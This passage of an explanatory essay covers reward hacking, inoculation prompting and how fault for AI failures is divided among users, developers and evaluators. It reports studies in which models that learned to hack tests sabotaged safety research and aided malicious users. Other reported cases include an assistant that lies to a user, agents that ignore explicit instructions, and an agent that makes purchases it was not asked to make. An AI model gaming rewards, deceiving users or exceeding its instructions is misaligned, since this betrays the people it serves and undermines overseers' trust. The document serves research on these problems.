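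Correcting the tests can be expensive, and OpenAI's reviewers missed many flaws even when they were looking for them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the instruction instead. A reward for delivering any box is wrong for the instruction "bring the red box" but right for "bring any box". If a robot already knows its colours, training it on the second instruction gives it no reason to learn to ignore the word "red". The developer can then go back to "bring the red box" when the robot starts work.

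Wichers and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one experiment, every example was a program written to pass a single visible test without solving the problem. With ordinary training prompts, a small model, Qwen-2-7B, learned to write such programs too. When the researchers added an instruction to the training prompts asking for this kind of program, and removed it for the evaluation, the model cheated less and solved more problems. With two of the four wordings of the instruction, it solved more than it had before training, although the training examples included no correct solutions. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples.

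They got similar results with three other faults in training data: a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with whatever the user says, and rudeness. Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", helped much less in the coding experiment, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and evaluation.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently and gave their paper the same main title, provide the simplest demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained in the usual way picked up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and kept the answers the same, the trained model often wrote in capitals but answered in English.

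### Why the instruction matters

Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for the effect. Let b(M, u) be how often model M shows the unwanted behaviour under instruction u. M₀ is the model before training, M₁ is the model after training with the altered instruction u′, and b\* is how often the behaviour appears in the training data. Then

b(M₁, u) = b(M₀, u) + k[b\* − b(M₀, u′)],

where k is the share of the change that carries over from u′ to the ordinary instruction u. Training changes the model only as far as its behaviour under u′ differs from the data. Suppose the model cheats 5% of the time under the ordinary instruction, every training example is a cheat, and k = 1:

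| Instruction used in training | Cheating under it before training | Cheating under the ordinary instruction after training |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary one | 5% | 100% |
| A weak request to cheat | 40% | 65% |
| A strong request to cheat | 95% | 10% |

With the strong request, the model already does nearly everything the examples show, so it has little left to learn. In a separate experiment on traits such as playfulness and brevity, Wichers and colleagues found that k was consistently close to 1. They also found that instructions usually gave better protection when they drew out more of the bad behaviour before training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked.

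This differs from the original idea behind the method, which was that a model allowed to cheat learns that it is obeying its instructions. Someone who worked on the project says in an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting* that they no longer believe that explanation. They think the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen the tendency to cheat.

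The fifth case fits that view poorly. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen-2-7B cheat, so the formula predicts that none would protect it, but some protected it well. Drawing out the behaviour in advance can't be the whole explanation, and the meaning of the instruction may matter in some other way.

### Reward hacking in production training

In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined the problem in reinforcement learning, using coding environments from the company's production training that were open to reward hacking. They found that models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated ways, another case of emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

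The Anthropic team then added a line to the system prompt used in training, describing reward hacking as acceptable. The models still hacked, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment*. Anthropic began using the method to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches models to associate reward hacking with bad character in general, and that permitting it breaks the association.

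Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the open model Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The description and the grader disagreed in every task, so an honest solution could not earn the reward. The researchers ran the training five times with ordinary prompts and five times with permissive ones, one of which included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with ordinary prompts became clearly more misaligned once they learned to hack. Those trained with permissive prompts also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to.

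Permission to reward hack worked only when it was in the instruction. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended it in debates. But after reinforcement learning with ordinary prompts, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

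Azarbal and colleagues introduced recontextualization in 2025. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on that answer as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. In the warehouse, a robot would act on "bring the red box and no other", but its training record would read "bring any box". It would learn to choose the red box even when told that any box will do. Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning instead gives the model the same permissive prompt when it acts and when it learns.

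Rewriting the instruction afterwards does not always help. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added permission to cheat to the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuned a model on them, but this did not prevent misalignment. The wording that works may also depend on the training method. Alex Mallen, who worked on the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that general permission was enough in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but that fine-tuning on fixed examples needed a specific description of the bad behaviour, which a developer cannot write without knowing how the model will cheat.

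### Where permission fails

Some of the benefit may come simply from using a fixed prompt in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that such a prompt, even with arbitrary content, can stop a habit from appearing when the prompt is absent, and that good habits can disappear along with bad ones. Varying the prompt's wording brought back the good habits, but also some of the bad. The prompt's meaning still seems to matter. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and prompts that described the bad behaviour did better than placebo prompts.

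If a model learns a behaviour under a particular prompt, that prompt can later bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest answers to everything else. When they then asked it questions unrelated to trivia under the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. In some of their experiments, harmless prompts or prompts with the opposite meaning had the same effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the network's internal activity is closer to its activity under the training prompt.

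Anthropic's main results come from tests without the training prompt, so they do not rule out this problem. But its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing, and both seem to help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers, 18.4% of its replies under the training prompt were misaligned. This fell to 3.1% when the training examples came from a model that reasoned before answering and the examples included that reasoning.

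Jose and Stastny mention a failed replication by another team, at AISI, which found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the open models it tested. Small changes in wording can also matter. In the experiment on agreeing with users, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked to.

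Permission also does not teach a model behaviour that is missing from its training data. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems. After inoculation, the models rarely corrected the user, which requires more than withholding agreement. The pylint task has the same limitation. A model trained with permission to do whatever passes the tests may avoid becoming misaligned more widely, but it still gets no reward for a correct fix that uses a different function name, so training it to be a better programmer requires fixing the tests.

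## Whether the human or the system is at fault

Calling something "underspecified" or "misspecified" does not establish who is at fault. A party is at fault only if it did something it should not have done, or failed to do something that others could reasonably expect of it. People often use these words to assign blame anyway, assuming that the human should have explained an underspecified task better, or that the system must have failed if the specification was correct.

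### User, developer and evaluator

"The human" can mean at least three parties. The user writes the instruction. The developer chooses the reward, the data and the training method. The evaluator judges outputs, for example by rating answers during training or by writing a benchmark's tests. When SWE-bench's tests rejected correct code, the fault was the evaluator's, not that of the person who reported the problem or the model that fixed it.

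Shah and colleagues discuss a case that involves all three parties. OpenAI had used people's preferences to train InstructGPT, an early language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave practical tips. The instruction was clear and the model followed it, so the answer was a failure only by the developer's standard.

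Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have included few harmful questions, so "answer informatively" and "answer harmless questions informatively" fitted the data about equally well. Alternatively, the people rating the answers may have preferred harmful but informative ones, because their instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers. If the first explanation is right, the developer's data were too narrow; if the second is right, the raters gave the wrong scores because they followed the developer's instructions. Calling either case "human error" would not identify who should change what.

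"The system is at fault" is also unclear. A robot can fall short of what a competent reader of its instructions would do, but it cannot pay for the damage, so someone else has to be responsible for the defect. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists three kinds of defect in US product liability law: design, manufacturing and warnings. If every seed produces a robot that takes the top box, the problem resembles a design defect. If only an unlucky seed does, it is closer to a manufacturing defect, although every copy of the model trained from that seed will share it. A developer who knows about the problem and does not tell the warehouse has failed to warn it adequately. In all three cases, the defect results from a company's choices.

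### "The task was underspecified, so the user is at fault"

One common argument runs as follows:

1. The task was underspecified.
2. Whoever gives an underspecified task answers for the result.
3. The user gave the task.
4. Therefore, the user is at fault.

The top-shelf robot went to the top shelf when a user asked for the only red box in the warehouse. An engineer could truthfully call the robot's task underspecified, meaning that its training fitted both "fetch red boxes" and "fetch top boxes". If "underspecified" refers to the training, premise 3 is false, because the developer, not the user, set the training task. If it refers to the instruction, premise 1 is false, because there was only one red box. The argument seems to work only because "underspecified" changes meaning partway through.

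The argument is stronger in the four-reds case, where the instruction is underspecified, only the user knows which box holds the customer's order, and adding the order number would take a few seconds. Holding users responsible for such gaps would also encourage them to write clearly.

Even so, premise 2 is too strong. Asking about the four red boxes takes much less time than guessing, so a user who gives a short instruction to a capable assistant can reasonably expect it to ask. A developer who sold a robot that never asks shares responsibility for the wrong boxes. The user's share of responsibility therefore depends on what people can reasonably expect of whoever receives the instruction. Courts have long faced this question with human agents.

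### How agency law treats open instructions

Agency law covers relationships in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and to perform acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them (quoted in Open Casebook).

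To illustrate the limits of an instruction, Open Casebook asks whether being told to fix the brakes would authorize someone to order the necessary parts, or to open a laboratory that develops new braking technology. Ordering parts is plainly incidental to the repair, but opening a laboratory is not. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) quotes an official comment that someone who wants a thing done will naturally also want the steps it requires.

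The section also defines a reasonable interpretation. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal in context. If a warehouse manager who calls maroon boxes "red" asks for a red box, a worker who knows about this usage should bring a maroon one, but a worker who has no way to know may bring an ordinary red one.

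This is close to the competent-reader test, but that test assumes the reader has to decide without asking. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent sometimes has a duty to seek clarification. A worker who guesses among four red boxes while the manager is nearby has not behaved reasonably, but the same guess may be reasonable if the manager is unreachable and the truck is about to leave.

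The law also supports a weaker version of premise 2. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent's authority depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants, even if the principal never specified the act. An agent who reasonably misunderstands an unclear instruction therefore still acts within its authority, and the principal is generally responsible for the consequences, though not for every result of giving an unclear instruction.

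Kolt applies the standard to a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The user has not said which platform to use, what kinds of transactions are allowed or how to find customers. Kolt argues that AI agents will have to interpret such instructions and use discretion, as human agents do. A rule against illegal conduct would help but would not settle subtler questions. Kolt therefore considers two further measures: imposing a duty of loyalty to the user, and training agents to remain uncertain about the user's goals so that they are more likely to ask for clarification.

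The duty of loyalty affects who is to blame because it covers much of what the instruction omits. According to the Restatement's comments, principals do not have to add explicit prohibitions to guard against disloyal agents. The user who wants a million dollars was not careless to leave out "don't sell my confidential data". Kolt also cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who points out that a principal may leave an instruction open on purpose, because the agent will know more when the time comes to act. Leaving details to a better-informed agent is often the reason for having one, so it is a mistake to treat every open task as a lapse, as Premise 2 does.

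These rules are hard to apply to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a legal agent has to agree to act under the principal's control, which software does not do. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that the company providing a purchasing agent could be the customer's legal agent instead. The company would then be liable when its software exceeded the customer's instructions, unless the customer had ratified the purchase by approving it afterwards. *AI agent agency* warns that structural differences prevent agency law from straightforwardly resolving alignment problems.

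One such difference is that, as Kolt notes, researchers cannot yet reliably determine what an AI agent "knows". This matters because Section 2.02 gives priority to the meaning that the agent knows the principal intends. In the replays of the UK incident, Mythos 5 could answer a question about its target correctly and still act against its answer. A court applying the rule to a person would infer knowledge from the correct answer, but it is less clear what to infer about a model.

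Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats liability for voluntary reliance on an agent separately from the external liability of developers and deployers. The separation is useful because a stranger whom an agent harms has not given it any instructions. Whether the user's request was clear may affect how the user and developer share the cost, but neither can use it as an excuse against the stranger's claim.

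### Counting unclear terms against their drafter

The contract law rule of contra proferentem seems to give more support to the argument against users. Janzen, in *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts*, explains that courts interpret ambiguous terms against the party who drafted them. Since the user drafted the prompt, any ambiguity in it would seem to count against the user.

According to the law firm Sprintlaw, UK courts tend to apply the rule only if the wording still has two plausible meanings after ordinary interpretation. It would not apply to the top-shelf robot, because "the red box" had only one plausible meaning.

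The four-reds instruction remains ambiguous, but the analogy is weak. Janzen's example is a consumer form contract, which courts typically construe against the company that wrote it, and this protects people who had little say over the wording. With an AI agent, the company often writes most of the text, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the terms of service, while the user adds a sentence or two. If an agent opens a file of passwords because a tool description labels it a "validation packet", the misleading words were written by whoever described the tool.

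A prompt also differs from a contract between opposing parties. An agent with a duty of loyalty may not exploit a gap in its principal's instructions, so holding the gap against the principal would defeat the purpose of that duty. Janzen asks how the drafting rules would apply when an AI writes the contract. Applying them would first require deciding whether the drafter is the person who requested the contract or the company that supplied the AI.

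### "The specification was correct, so the system is at fault"

A second argument moves the blame away from people:

1. The specification was correct.
2. If a system does the wrong thing despite a correct specification, the system is at fault.
3. Therefore, the system is at fault.

In the subtitle of their paper, "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals", Shah and colleagues use "correct" to mean that the feedback in training was right, not that it singled out one goal. Later in the paper, they describe that feedback as "underspecified", because several goals fit it.

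One of their experiments shows how much this leaves to the developer. An agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but each destroy one monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes and then ran it for 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields could do well in training. In the longer runs, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as one trained on 200-step episodes.

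The reward was correct throughout, but somebody chose to stop each episode after 25 steps. If "specification" means only the reward, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 is false because the developer can cause the failure through the data. If it means everything that determines which goal the agent learns, premise 1 is false, though premise 2 is more plausible. Langosco and colleagues use the broader meaning when they write that more varied environments or a different inductive bias may be necessary "to specify" the intended behaviour in new situations.

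The argument still has some merit. The short episodes contained evidence about the right goal, since the agent sometimes got points for apples and never for shields. A better learner might have inferred the right goal from it. Describing the reward as correct also helps engineers avoid wasting time rewriting it.

Developers also cannot anticipate everything. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She usually met friends in restaurants, so it learned to book restaurants rather than follow her preferences. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant tries to talk her out of it by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

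The assistant is defective, but at first perhaps nobody is at fault, because it would be unreasonable to blame the developer for not including a pandemic in the original training data. A developer who kept selling the assistant a year into the pandemic, without checking whether it could still schedule a meeting, would be at fault. Even if the model and training data were the same in both years, the developer would have had time to find the problem.

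### "Clearer wording removed the failure, so the wording was at fault"

The third argument starts from a successful repair:

1. When the user worded the instruction more clearly, the failure disappeared.
2. If changing something removes a failure, that thing was at fault.
3. Therefore, the wording was at fault.

A fair test can establish premise 1 by showing that the wording made a difference. Premise 2 then moves from what would have prevented the failure to who should have prevented it. If a pharmacist puts the wrong pills in a bottle, the patient could catch the mistake by comparing the pills with a picture online, but the pharmacist is still at fault because patients rely on pharmacists to fill prescriptions correctly.

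Premise 2 also implies fault where there is none. When the robot took "red" to mean "on the top shelf", either naming the right shelf or retraining the robot would have worked. Premise 2 therefore implies that both the wording and the training were at fault, but "bring the red box" was clear. Stronger wording also worked in the shutdown experiments, and it would be the same mistake to conclude from this that the original wording was at fault.

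The best defence of the argument is that blame should fall on whoever could have prevented the failure most easily. Some legal scholars argue that whoever can avoid a loss at the lowest cost should bear it, because this gives that party a reason to prevent it. If rewording a request takes ten seconds and retraining a robot takes 200 hours of labour, the user seems to be that party.

The comparison depends on the number of requests. Retraining takes 200 hours, or 720,000 seconds, so at ten seconds per reworded request, it saves time overall once it spares users from rewording more than 72,000 requests. A fleet of robots handling 10,000 such requests a day would pass that point in just over a week. The user also has to know which wording works. Someone who doesn't know that the robot misunderstands colours may try several descriptions of the box before thinking to mention the shelf, and the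 developer is in a much better position to discover the problem. If the user could easily have prevented the error, that is therefore a reason to blame them only if they could have known what to do.

### One purchase, three parties

*AI Agents and the Law* discusses an AI agent that exceeded its user's wishes by buying eggs for $31.43. Suppose a user asked a similar agent only to find the cheapest eggs available for delivery, and the agent found some and bought them. The instruction was clear, since a request to find eggs does not include buying them.

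Suppose also that the company behind the agent had hired outside evaluators to rate its work in training. The company's guidelines were to rate attempts higher if they ended in a purchase. The evaluators followed these guidelines even when the request was only for a price, and the agent learned to buy whatever it found.

| Question | Answer | Party |
|---|---|---|
| What taught the agent to buy? | High ratings for unwanted purchases | Evaluators |
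| Who should have acted differently? | Whoever wrote guidelines that rewarded those purchases | Developer |
| What is the cheapest repair before the next order? | Add "do not buy anything" to the request | User |

The evaluators helped cause the mistake through their ratings, but they did the job they had agreed to do. The user can prevent the next mistake in a few seconds, but had no reason to expect this one. The developer is at fault because it should have considered requests that do not call for a purchase.

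Fault depends on what each party knew, what it had agreed to do and what the others could reasonably expect of it, so it cannot be determined from the agent's behaviour or weights. If the guidelines had told evaluators to penalize unwanted purchases, and the evaluators had ignored this to save time, they would be largely at fault. Their ratings would be the same, though, so training with the same seed would produce an identical agent, and the user's quick repair would work equally well.

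The easiest fix can also change while the fault stays the same. For one user on one afternoon, the best option is to add a few words to the instruction. With a million users, it would be easier for the developer to make the agent ask for confirmation before every payment. That would stop unwanted purchases without retraining, although the agent would still have learned the wrong thing from its ratings.

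### When a taxonomy files disobedience under design

The difference between fault and repair also affects statistics about why AI agents fail. MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a widely used taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents work on a task together. It sorts failures into 14 modes in three categories. An earlier version called one category "specification issues", and the latest version calls it "system design issues".

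Later papers describe this category as though it were mostly about unclear instructions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes it as "ambiguous role definitions or absent termination criteria" and attributes about 42% of failures to it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as "specification ambiguity, role unclarity, missing constraints". A reader could easily conclude that about 42% of failures happen because people did not explain what they wanted.

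The modes inside the category tell a different story. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) sets out the taxonomy with a share of failures for each mode:

| Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Not recognizing when the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Repeating steps or losing the conversation history | 18.5% |
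| Whole category | 44.2% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* defines disobeying the task specification as ignoring explicit instructions. This mode makes up more than a quarter of the category, and it is a poor example of a human failing to give clear instructions. Without the two disobedience modes, the category would fall from 44.2% to 30.9% of failures. Many of the remaining failures may not involve unclear instructions either, since an agent can repeat a step or forget an earlier message even when someone has described its task well.

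When an agent proceeds despite an ambiguity instead of asking for clarification, MAST counts the failure as misalignment between agents, not under the category that once had "specification" in its name. This failure mode involves ambiguity most directly, so its share of failures, 6.8%, is MAST's most relevant number for how often unclear instructions cause trouble.

MAST's grouping makes more sense as a guide to repair. The developer of a multi-agent system can add a step that compares the output with the original request, or a rule that stops the agents when they repeat themselves. Disobedience is a design issue in the sense that a better design might catch it, but that doesn't show whether the instruction was clear. The 44.2% should therefore not count as evidence against the people who wrote the instructions.

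*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST for single agents that operate a computer and sorts the same modes differently. It keeps a separate code for disobeying a task specification, and puts losing the conversation history and failing to recognize the end of a task in two other groups. Ignored instructions can therefore be counted on their own.

The shares also depend on which failures a taxonomy includes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with its own list of 65 failure types, which covers problems in building and maintaining agent systems as well as in running them. It found that 63% of the failure episodes it had collected from GitHub were of types with no counterpart in MAST. When the researchers inspected 50 episodes individually, they judged that 39 (78%) fit no MAST mode, whereas the type-by-type comparison had put the number at 33. The two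 methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain. But adding the kinds of failures that MAST leaves out would lower the share due to ignored instructions, even if agents ignored just as many.
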